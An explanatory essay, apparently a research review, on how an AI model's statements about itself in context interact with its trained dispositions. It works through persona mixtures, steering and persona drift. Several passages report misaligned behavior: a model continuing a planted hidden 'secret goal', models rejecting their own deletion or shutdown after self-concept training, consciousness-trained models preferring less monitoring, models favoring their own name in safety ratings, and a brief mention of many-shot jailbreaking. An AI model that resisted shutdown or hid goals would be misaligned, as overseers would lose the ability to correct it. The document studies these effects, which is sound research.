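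Marks and colleagues apply the idea to post-trained assistants. They ask what sort of character would give the reply in each training example, and predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. A self-description in the context should also be evidence about the Assistant's character, but only for that conversation.

### The case for persona selection

Marks and colleagues mostly collect evidence about training. Models that learn to insert security flaws into code also become more likely to express a wish to harm people. Models that learn to use archaic names for birds begin to state that the United States has 38 states. In each case, the two behaviors involve unrelated topics, but a person who does one is more likely to do the other.

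Persona selection is easy to fit to results after the fact. Careless programmers probably write far more insecure code than malicious ones, so it could also have explained a model that merely became sloppy. But training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious if the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code. This result is more convincing evidence for persona selection, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad character.

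In one example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal for a rogue AI, and they think it very unlikely that post-training would have encouraged it. The model then gave an ordinary, harmless visible reply. It is hard to tell whether the planted words selected a villain or only a villain's way of talking, because a villain hiding its goal would also have given a harmless reply.

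Researchers have also looked inside the networks and found that a post-trained model mostly reuses the features it formed in pretraining to represent people and fictional characters. In GPT-4o, for example, a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters strongly controls the misbehavior that follows training on bad examples. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

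### A mixture of two characters

If each run has one persona k behind both the self-description s and the later behavior b, then

P(b | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) P(b | k).

P(k | s) is the probability that persona k is speaking, given the statement. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(k | s) = P(k) P(s | k) / Σⱼ P(j) P(s | j),

where P(k) is the persona's *prior*, its probability before the statement.

Suppose a model has only two personas, a reckless one with a prior of 0.05 and a cautious one with a prior of 0.95. When asked about risk, the reckless persona says "I take risks" 60% of the time and the cautious one 2%. The reckless persona takes a risky option 80% of the time and the cautious one 10%. Before the model says anything about itself, it therefore takes the risky option in 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% of runs.

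The reckless persona is 30 times as likely to produce the sentence "I take risks", so the sentence raises the odds of that persona from 1:19 to 30:19, a probability of about 0.61. Risky choices occur 80% of the time with the reckless persona and 10% of the time otherwise, so their overall rate becomes 0.61 × 80% + 0.39 × 10%, or about 53%.

Strong post-training might leave the reckless persona with a prior of only 0.001.

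| | Prior of 0.05 | Prior of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless persona after "I take risks" | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Risky choices before the statement | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Risky choices after the statement | 53% | 12.0% |

The statement is equally strong evidence in both columns. Post-training could therefore make the alternative characters so improbable that a model's statements about itself have almost no effect on its later behavior, even if the network takes them fully into account.

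Statements that every persona makes have little effect either. If the cautious persona says "I try to be careful" 95% of the time and the reckless one 90%, the statement lowers the rate of risky choices only from 13.5% to 13.3%. Many real self-descriptions may be like this. When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations to models and asked in which they would show more of a given behavior, the answers correlated at 0.22 with what the models did. Answers about AI systems in general correlated at 0.16, so most of that modest accuracy didn't depend on knowing which model was answering.

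### Why asking shouldn't change the average

In the first example, 4.9% of runs produce "I take risks" (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%), and these runs go on to take the risky option 53% of the time. In the other 95.1%, the missing statement is weak evidence of caution, and the rate falls to 11.5%. The average over all runs is

0.049 × 52.9% + 0.951 × 11.5% = 13.5%,

which is the rate without the question. In general,

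Σₛ P(s) P(b | s) = P(b),

provided that the question itself doesn't make some personas more likely. A reply gives evidence about which persona is speaking, but it doesn't alter how often each persona speaks.

This is compatible with a large feedback effect. Typing "I take risks" into every transcript raises the rate of risky choices from 13.5% to 53%. If the experimenter instead asks the question and keeps whatever answer the model gives, the overall rate stays at 13.5%, but the runs become more coherent because the model's answer about risk helps predict its choice. Without the question, every run reaches the gamble with the same 13.5% chance of a risky choice.

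Asking the question doesn't change the average results for a sequence of gambles either. In the ideal mixture, the model takes the risky option twice in a row in 4.15% of runs, with or without the question. If the two choices were independent, the figure would be 1.8%. The first choice is evidence about the persona, so the model's choices would be consistent even without a self-description. If a real model made matching choices more often after the question than without it, the self-description would be creating some of the consistency.

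The test that follows from this needs three groups of conversations, all ending in the same gamble:

- In the first, there is no question about risk.
- In the second, the user asks whether the model takes risks, and the model's reply stays in the context unedited.
- In the third, the user asks the same question, but a neutral placeholder replaces the reply.

The third group is necessary because the question alone can have an effect. It raises the subject of risk, and in the training text people may ask it more often of those who look reckless. If the rates in the three groups are 13.5%, 20% and 20%, the question accounts for the whole increase, and the replies have averaged out as expected from an ideal mixture. If the rates are 13.5%, 28% and 20%, the replies add 8 points on average, which an ideal mixture can't explain. The model might be giving its own words too much weight, as Gemma did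 with its answers about latitude. The placeholder could also have an effect, so the experimenter should try more than one. Detecting a shift of 2 points at two standard errors would take about 2,300 runs per group.

### Two partial tests

No study appears to have run this test with self-descriptions the model wrote freely. The closest is the questionnaire study by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which models did a task either right after a questionnaire or in a fresh conversation. If the questions had been neutral, an ideal mixture would have predicted the same average behavior in both conditions.

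But the questions weren't neutral. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, which can shift the model's behavior toward that policy. The study had no group in which a placeholder replaced the model's answers, so any such shift may have had little to do with the answers themselves.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared a model's internal state with and without a question about itself. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to track four states, including impulsivity, and asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 after each reply. The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the next ordinary reply.

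A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the reading by the same amount, so almost any sudden request for a number may disturb the reading without a change of character. Without this neutral question, a researcher could easily have mistaken the disturbance for an effect of self-description. Martorell and Bianchi also removed each question and rating before the next turn, so their experiment can't show what happens to later behavior.

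### Measuring the shift inside the network

If a self-description changes which persona is speaking, the change should be visible in the activations before the next choice. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to look for it. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in some replies and avoid it in others. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the trait's *persona vector*. Adding the sycophancy vector to the activations (*steering*) makes the model flatter the user. When the researchers varied the system prompt, the activation of the vector before a reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

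An experimenter could measure the activation of a recklessness vector just after the model writes "I take risks" and just before it chooses whether to gamble. If the sentence raised the activation, and the model gambled more often in runs with higher activation, this would support the mixture account.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) made similar internal measurements in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They began with small networks that predicted the rolls of one of three biased dice, with no label identifying the die. The researchers knew the correct probability that each die was in use. The networks' activations contained a blend of three vectors, one per die, with weights that closely tracked those probabilities. Changing the weights changed the networks' predictions to match.

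Yan and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements by one of three personas, followed by "Another statement about myself:". As the list grew from 0 to 128 statements, the weight on the right persona rose from one-third to 0.95. Nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for a real language model, and they didn't test whether changing these persona weights changes what the model writes. Fitting the activations to only three personas also leaves out any other characters that may have been present.

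Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how well a mixture predicts a model's answers. They used five personas that post-training suppresses, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Up to 128 earlier exchanges asked the model whether it would say some statement, and the researchers filled in the answers that the persona would give. They then asked about a new statement. Their formula for the odds of the persona is

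log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m,

where b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of earlier answers, m is the strength of any steering, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on data left out of the fitting.

Because of the exponent, each answer adds less evidence than the one before. If γ were 1 and α were 0.5, a persona with a prior of 0.05 would reach even odds after about 9 answers, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 48. This agrees with the two-persona example, in which one sentence can't make a very improbable character likely. Steering acted like a change in the prior, and the persona selection model describes much of post-training the same way.

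Bigelow and colleagues considered only one persona at a time against everything else, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. More importantly for self-description, both the evidence and the outcome were answers about what the model would say. The formula predicts how claims to be a psychopath lead to more such claims, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would also act like one when making decisions.

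*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) found in 22 open models that a single word can influence the next answer. In most runs, the model was told to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Armstrong put "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. The first answer left a signal in the activations, and the more similar the signals from two questions were, the more strongly an answer to one shifted the answer to the other in the same direction. Removing one component shared by all the topics left at most 17% of the effect.

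This component is the same for chess, food and politicians, so it looks more like a general record of having answered yes or no than a detailed picture of the speaker. Models also use it differently. Pushing the activations along it moved the second answer in the opposite direction for 0% to 21% of questions in three base models, but for 14% to 49% in their post-trained versions. In one Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that reads this component. A mixture is compatible with some of this, because the same "yes" may mean different things from a survey respondent and from an assistant. Still, assuming that a statement's effect in one setting will carry over to another is risky.

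### Do words and choices share a character?

The formula holds only if the persona that says "I take risks" is also the one that later makes the choice. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this link in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied the same steering to each model while it filled in questionnaires and, separately, while it chose how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. They built the steering directions from several kinds of material and counted how often the effect clearly exceeded that of random directions.

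| Source of the steering direction | Clear effects on choices | Clear effects on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and broad personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

One method in the first row followed Anthropic's recipe for persona vectors. It changed what the models said about risk, but their choices stayed within the range that random directions produced. The instructions seemed to affect both what the models said and what they chose, but partly because they contained cues such as "flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed such cues from the steering directions, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. The researchers could also combine two directions to make a model report more caution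 while taking more risk, or the reverse, which worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

If talk and choices depended on two independent characters, "I take risks" would leave the rate of risky choices at 13.5%. These results suggest such a separation for risk-taking, and they are the best evidence against a single reckless persona that controls both. Choices in different games may not depend on one character either, since directions from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. However, the models are small, and the study covers only single decisions. Steering also differs from putting a sentence in the context, although prompting with the same kinds of material produced a similar pattern. Anthropic's steering did change behavior, but the behaviors were flattery and talk of unethical acts, which are ways of talking, and a character description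 should influence those most easily.

### When post-training does more than select

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their model explains. In one of their experiments, a coin flip in the user's turn decides whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will work out a dice probability or help poison a city's water. Claude completed the user's turn with "heads", which leads to the harmless task, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. The base model gave the two outcomes about equal odds. So post-training affected text that wasn't supposed to be the Assistant's, either because the Assistant's traits had leaked into other characters or because the network itself had acquired preferences. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also treats the Assistant as more than one character among many, using it as the reference point for how other personas judge which texts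 are their own.

They also consider a *router*, a simple mechanism that picks a persona to suit the topic. Suppose one persona has knowledge up to 2025 and another only up to 2020. A model could learn to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics by switching to the second persona whenever the topic comes up, without either persona lying. If a router also switched personas between a question about attitudes to money and a choice about it, one persona might say "I'm cautious" and another might handle the gamble. The statement would then describe the first persona correctly but be useless for predicting the choice.

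Post-training can change what a character does as well as how likely it is to appear. Suppose that training on tasks with uncertain rewards raised the cautious persona's rate of risky choices from 10% to 40%, but that persona still said "I take risks" only 2% of the time. If the reckless persona had a probability of 0.001, the model would take the risky option in 40% of runs overall and in 41% of runs where it had called itself a risk-taker. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like any persona from pretraining, though they had not seen this happen by early 2026.

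The mixture formula is hard to refute because a researcher can always add a character who talks cautiously and plays boldly. To get a testable prediction, the researcher has to measure the characters first. They could prompt a model to play a reckless person and a cautious one, and record how often each says "I take risks" and how often each gambles. They could then estimate the prior from the share of unprompted runs that contain the statement. If these measurements matched the first example, the formula would predict risky choices in 53% of the unprompted runs with the statement, and a rate of 20% would be strong evidence against it.

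## When a self-statement contradicts training, which governs behavior?

In the two-persona example, "I take risks" changed the model's behavior far less when training had made the reckless persona very improbable. The same holds without assuming personas, because a self-description shifts odds already set by the weights and the prompt, and the shift has little effect on behavior when those odds are extreme.

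### Adding a statement to a disposition

The arithmetic is simplest in log odds. If a model gambles with probability p, its log odds of gambling are L = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at even odds and negative below them. In the simplest account, a self-description adds a fixed amount δ:

L after the statement = L before it + δ.

Take δ = 1.5 for "I'm bold", which multiplies the odds of gambling by about 4.5.

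| Gambling rate before | Rate after "I'm bold" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 10% | 33% | 23 points |
| 1% | 4.3% | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.35 points |

The statement makes gambling more likely than not only if δ exceeds the model's distance from even odds, which is 2.2 for a model that gambles 10% of the time, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. By this standard, the weights govern behavior in the last three rows. A statement that falls short of this threshold can still matter, because going from 1% to 4.3% means more than four times as many gambles, which is serious if the "gamble" is deleting a customer's files without asking.

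Real effects may not add up this neatly. Training also affects δ, because it teaches the network how much to rely on each kind of text. Training can therefore make a model hard to sway either by moving its starting point far from even odds or by teaching it to give self-statements little weight.

### Facts that models know well

Most experiments on conflicts between context and training concern facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a given film. In one condition, a sentence with a contradicting answer came just before the question. In another, the model's own answer already appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then presented the contradicting sentence as a new source.

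Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the contradicting answer 99.1% of the time in the first condition and 85.1% in the second. In the second condition, it switched less often on familiar subjects, from 95.3% of the time for the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 71.7% for the third with the most. Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in page views cut the odds of switching by 31% to 40%, though the result was less robust for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is roughly what the sum predicts if frequent exposure in training moves the starting point.

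The model's own answer matched its training here, so the experiment doesn't test a self-statement that contradicts training. It also doesn't show that the answer caused the whole 14-point drop, because only the second condition included the words "New source disagrees".

Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to ignore it and use their own knowledge. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted its answer essentially every time. When told to ignore it, GPT-5.5 still adopted its answer 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Only the instruction differed, not the weights or the document, so it must have changed how much the document influenced the answers.

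Such an instruction doesn't always keep the context from influencing the model. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that a conflicting passage lowered accuracy even on tasks that required only stored knowledge. The less plausible the passage was, the more the models relied on what they had learned in training.

It is reasonable for a model to defer to a document about an obscure film, since the document may be right, but these results don't show how much a model defers to a claim about itself, such as "I'm bold." Wang and colleagues did test dispositions, and there too the preferences a model had stated less consistently were easier to shift.

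### Using a claim without holding to it

A model can act on a claim in its context and still drop it when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective. They also trained versions of the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that assumed the claim was true.

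Prompting and training both made the model use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs, for instance by having a second model argue against them over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the false fact, while the trained model usually defended it. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were fragile even after training.

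In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how often a model acts on a false fact from its prompt without naming the prompt as the source. Qwen3-8B did this in only 9% of its answers to simple questions. When it went along with the claim, it nearly always named the source. A readout of its internal activations also contained many words such as "false" and "incorrect".

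They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. After training on 10,000 facts, the rate for facts it had never seen rose from 9% to 86%, and the words about falsity largely disappeared from the readout. Training had changed how much the model relied on its prompt, which is the second way weights can affect the outcome. These beliefs still held up less well under pushback than beliefs that Sutradhar and Roger trained in directly.

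These results are also about facts, but they suggest a test for dispositions. If saying "I'm bold" raises a model's gambling rate from 20% to 50%, an experimenter can ask the model to reconsider before its choice is final. A return to 20% would suggest that the statement changed the model's behavior without replacing its underlying disposition.

### How many statements does it take?

One sentence may be too weak to overcome a strong disposition, but a long series of them may not be. Bigelow and colleagues studied dispositions by planting up to 128 answers in a persona's voice. By their formula, the probability of the persona follows an S-curve as the answers accumulate, rising slowly at first, then quickly around one half, and then leveling off.

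With the same invented constants as before (γ = 1 and α = 0.5), the formula gives these probabilities for two personas.

| Earlier answers in the persona's voice | Persona that starts at 5% | Persona that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 74% | 5% |
| 64 | 99% | 75% |
| 128 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With the second persona, the same model appears to follow its weights after 4 answers and the context after 128. The formula predicts fairly well when a persona will overtake the model's default. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with what Bigelow and colleagues observed in Llama-3.1-8B.

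Larger models weren't more resistant, at least in the one case tested. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The number of examples needed also depended on the behavior. In a further test, the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and the model had to apply the swapped labels to new sentences. It needed substantially more examples to do this than to match the personas. It may be easier to keep answering as a psychopath would than to keep doing a familiar task wrongly, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

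A model that writes all its own turns will rarely make many statements that contradict its training. If it has a 0.1% chance of speaking as a given persona, it is very unlikely to produce even the first few answers as that persona. Long runs of such statements come from people who can write the assistant's earlier turns. Some of them are attackers, who use many invented examples to get past a model's safety training, which is called *many-shot jailbreaking*.

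### GPT-4o as Gemini

A single line of context reversed a model's behavior in a study of favoritism. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to put one of the names after each word. In the public chat interface, GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's in 98.4% of its answers. In the developer interface, with no system prompt identifying the model, it did so in 52.7%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

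Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt identifying the model either correctly or as its rival. They also measured preferences between companies and between their chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google.

| Preference | With the correct identity | With the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
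| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% |

The favoritism also affected evaluations, though by less. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot 0.15 points safer when the chatbot ran on GPT than when it ran on Gemini. As Gemini, GPT-4o rated the GPT version 0.55 points less safe than the Gemini version.

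In the first row, the context clearly determined GPT-4o's preference, but without an identity in the prompt, GPT-4o had no overall preference between the two names. Where the weights did contain a strong preference, as with Gemini's for Pichai, the same kind of prompt hardly changed it. Gemini's preference for its own name over GPT's also fell only to about even. And the tendency to favor whatever the prompt identifies as "you" must itself come from training.

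GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are well behind current models, and the identity was in the system prompt, which models learn to follow. But the study suggests a way to test a statement in the model's own turn. When Lehr and colleagues asked the two models, "Which version of Claude are you?", both answered that they were Claude 2.0. An experimenter could leave that reply in the conversation and then give the model the word task. If the model now favored Claude, but didn't when a placeholder replaced the reply, its own false statement would have changed which model it favored.

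### Saying it and being trained to say it

A developer can also train a self-description into a model's weights. Wu and colleagues trained ten open models on about 340 first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set came from one belief, such as that one is incapable. On parts of a questionnaire that the training didn't cover, the models' choices moved 14 to 24 percentage points toward the trained belief.

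The models' behavior changed too. Wu and colleagues took factual questions that two versions of Qwen3-8B both answered correctly and added "I don't know" as an option. The version trained to be incapable gave that option a probability of 20.3%, compared with 3.6% for the version trained to be capable.

The prompt-only experiments, on four of the models, allow a direct comparison. Each cell below shows the effect of training, then the effect of a one-sentence statement in the prompt. Both are differences, in percentage points, between a negative belief and its positive counterpart.

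| Behavior | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to state a need | 12.6 / 11.1 | 15.3 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 10.4 | 15.0 / 16.5 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 6.8 / 2.6 | 15.8 / 2.2 | 11.9 / 7.0 | 4.8 / 8.5 |
| Stops after hearing that it was wrong | 12.8 / 10.5 | 9.2 / 2.6 | 11.7 / 12.5 | 11.8 / 13.7 |
| Gives up on a hard problem | 13.0 / 33.5 | 20.9 / 32.0 | 10.0 / 33.9 | 10.5 / 21.2 |

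In 9 of the 16 cells, the sentence had a larger effect than the training. The earlier persona prompts suggested that context would have less effect, since they changed what models said about themselves but hardly changed what they did. A likely reason for the difference is that these beliefs bear directly on the behavior. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of training having the larger effect. It became much more likely to answer "I don't know" after training, but no prompt changed that rate by more than about 2 points, even with a long persona description and 16 examples.

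However, the training in this comparison used only a few hundred short replies, far less than a developer's full post-training. The table therefore doesn't show that one sentence can affect a commercial assistant's behavior as strongly as its trained dispositions do.

Prompting and training may also have influenced the questionnaire answers in different ways. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how closely each possible reply resembled the text that expressed the belief. The effect of a trained belief remained, but the coefficient for a persona description in the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The prompted models may have been choosing replies that sounded like their prompt.

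Llama-3.1-8B's questionnaire score shifted by 22.0 points when the training sentences were the model's own replies and by 16.5 points when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam. So three-quarters of the effect occurred even when the model wasn't trained on its own replies.

### Training a model on what "I" means

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. They kept preferences out of the dialogues, and an independent model checked that no dialogue expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. Different versions learned that "I" meant the parameters, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The researchers then described a plan to end one of these five things, such as deleting every copy of the parameters, and asked the model to approve or reject it.

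They report that each version became 8 to 52 points more likely to reject the plan that would end what it identified with. The paper describes these figures as changes from the untrained models, but the rates in its appendix don't support that. The last two columns below are averages of those rates over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Reported increase in rejection | Change from the untrained models | Difference from the other four trained versions |
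|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 45 | 18 | 47 |
| Running process | 52 | 32 | 55 |
| Model family | 27 | 43 | 24 |
| Goal | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Preferences | 24 | −6 | 24 |

The reported figures are close to the last column, so they seem to compare each version with the other trained versions. That comparison still shows that the content of the self-description matters, because models that learned different meanings of "I" resisted different plans. It doesn't show that the training always made models more resistant than before. The untrained models already rejected a change to their preferences 97% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. (The untrained averages are also rough, since one model, gpt-oss-120b, often declined to decide.)

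A second scenario gives better evidence that the models were using what they had learned. It was a proposal to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to another system. The versions that identified with their parameters approved 74% of the time if the replacement was an identical copy, but only 18% if it was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved 47% of the time for a copy and 58% for an unrelated model. If the training had only made models more protective in general, they would have had little reason to accept the copy.

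Hao and Ho didn't run a prompt-only version, but they describe related work, *The Artificial Self* (2026), which used system prompts to set what a model identified with and then measured its behavior on a misalignment task.

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to claim that they are conscious. According to Hao and Ho, this was enough to produce a group of related preferences about shutdown, deletion of the weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. The training taught the models a claim about their nature, but the preferences were about how people should treat them.

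### Why training effects don't measure feedback

In all three studies, the self-description doesn't have to be in the context when the model acts. A training study changes the weights and then usually starts a new conversation without the self-description, so training could have a large effect on behavior even if the model's self-descriptions don't feed back into it.

In the clearest example, Wu and colleagues measured behavior from the probabilities that trained models gave to ready-made replies, without having them generate any text. The models couldn't call themselves incapable before choosing "I don't know", so their own statements can't have caused the effect.

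The models trained by Hao and Ho reasoned before they decided. One of them could have written "I am my parameters" in its reasoning and then rejected the deletion partly because of that sentence, so some of the training effect might be feedback. To find out how much, an experimenter could resample the reasoning until it contained no such sentence, as Montoya and colleagues did with remarks about being tested, and see how far the rejection rate fell.

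To put training and context in direct conflict, a test could give a model trained to be incapable the sentence "I'm very capable" in its context, and do the reverse for a model trained to be capable. If the two effects simply add, the results with the sentence in the prompt can be predicted from Wu and colleagues' table. In Qwen3-8B, training changes how often the model answers "I don't know" by 15.8 points, and the sentence changes it by 2.2. The model trained to be incapable should therefore give that answer 13.6 points more often than the model trained to be capable. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effects are 4.8 and 8.5 points, so the model trained to be incapable should give it 3.7 points less often.

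Wu and colleagues tested whether trained beliefs survive a change of role, though they didn't run these pairs. The training prompt had cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counselor. When they removed that prompt, or replaced it with "You are a helpful assistant", the trained shift on the questionnaire fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. So a neutral change of context weakened the trained self-description but didn't remove it. The corresponding test of feedback would keep the training prompt and put "I'm very capable" in the model's own turn.

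## How long does an early self-statement last?

Unlike a trained disposition, a self-description in the context can lose its effect before the conversation ends. Most experiments so far test the model soon after the statement, but a real user may not mention the restaurant until twenty messages after the model said "I'm cautious", or until the next day.

### Fading, vanishing and lasting

Attention is one reason the effect of an early self-statement can fade. For each new token, the attention shares across the whole text add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, a ten-token statement would get 2% of it in a context of 500 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 5,000. Real models spread it very unevenly, so this is only a rough guide. Recent text also tends to have more influence, since in most writing the next words depend mainly on the last few sentences.

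Later turns can also contradict the statement. If a user objects that the model has not been cautious at all, or if the model describes itself as liking risk, the context contains two conflicting descriptions.

A statement can also lose its influence suddenly. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software drops some messages, and a statement in them stops affecting the model directly unless a summary preserves it.

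A statement can also last longer than its position in the text suggests. The model may repeat it, which puts a fresh copy near the end of the context. The statement may also influence other text the model writes, such as advice against backing a friend's café, and that text stays in the context after the statement's direct effect has faded. Some software also saves a model's notes in a file and loads them into later conversations.

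### A half-life for "I'm bold"

Suppose "I'm bold" raises a model's gambling rate by 20 percentage points at first, and this effect halves every four turns. (A turn here means a user message and the reply to it.) After n turns, the effect is

E(n) = 20 × 2^(−n/4),

which is 10 points after four turns and 5 after eight. If the model says "I'm bold" again at turn 8, the effect returns to 20 points and starts to fall again.

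| Turns since the first statement | Effect if said once | Effect if said again at turn 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 5 |

The last column assumes that the second statement replaces the first. If their effects add, the total at turn 8 is 25 points.

The effect may also settle at some level instead of fading to nothing, perhaps because the model has given bold advice in the meantime. With a floor of 4 points, the formula becomes E(n) = 4 + 16 × 2^(−n/4), which gives 8 points after eight turns and 5 after sixteen. (If each restatement made another more likely, the effect could even grow.)

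### Measuring the curve

To measure how the effect of a self-statement changes with distance, an experimenter can write a 20-turn conversation about neutral subjects that ends with the gamble, then insert either "I'm bold" or "I'm cautious" 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns before the end. Every version should be the same length, because length alone can change how a model behaves. The experimenter then compares the effects of the two statements at each distance.

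This design keeps the text between the statement and the gamble the same, so it measures only the statement's direct effect. In a second version, the model writes its own replies after the statement. If the effect at 16 turns is 1 point with fixed replies and 6 points with the model's own replies, the additional 5 points come from the text the model wrote after the statement.

Each test should also run on a separate copy of the conversation. If the experimenter offered a gamble at turn 4 and again at turn 8 of the same conversation, the model's first choice would be in its context when it made the second.

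Small effects take many runs to detect. For a model that gambles about 20% of the time, detecting a 20-percentage-point effect at two standard errors takes about 30 runs per group. A 5-point effect takes about 500, and a 1.25-point effect about 8,000. An effect that seems to have disappeared by turn 16 may therefore be too small for the experiment to detect.

### Eight rounds with Llama 2

No study has measured how long the effect of a model's statement about itself lasts. Most of the related evidence concerns *persona drift*, in which a model gradually stops acting as the character its system prompt describes.

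In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's message with a set question. For example, they asked a chatbot with the instruction "Always reply in French" what it does in London as a tourist, and a program checked the language of the answer. Across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and began to follow the other chatbot's.

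They also tracked the share of attention that the system prompt received in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model. This share stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it shrink a little with every token. When they increased attention to the system prompt, the larger model followed it better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. This is consistent with fading attention causing drift, but more attention to an instruction would probably help a model follow it whatever caused the drift.

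These models are long out of date, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews more recent studies that also found that models follow instructions less well in longer conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The system prompt assigned a fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary help with things like recipes and travel plans in the other half.

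The models gradually fell out of character in both kinds of conversation, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved toward those they gave with no character. Truncation wasn't the cause, because each model's longest conversation fitted well within its context window. The models stayed in character better when the user kept asking about the character. This would be expected if restatement renews the effect, because each interview question prompts the model to describe itself again. But ordinary tasks also give a model more reason to stop playing the character, and the models' answers to questions about the character's background and expertise got worse at about the same rate in both settings.

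Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' replies diverged at each turn and estimated the level at which the divergence would stop growing. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered this level by only about a seventh, from 20.4 to 17.6.

### The Assistant Axis

A model can drift from its default assistant persona even if nobody has assigned it a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's default behavior. They call the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end,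 and roles such as ghost and hermit lie near the other.

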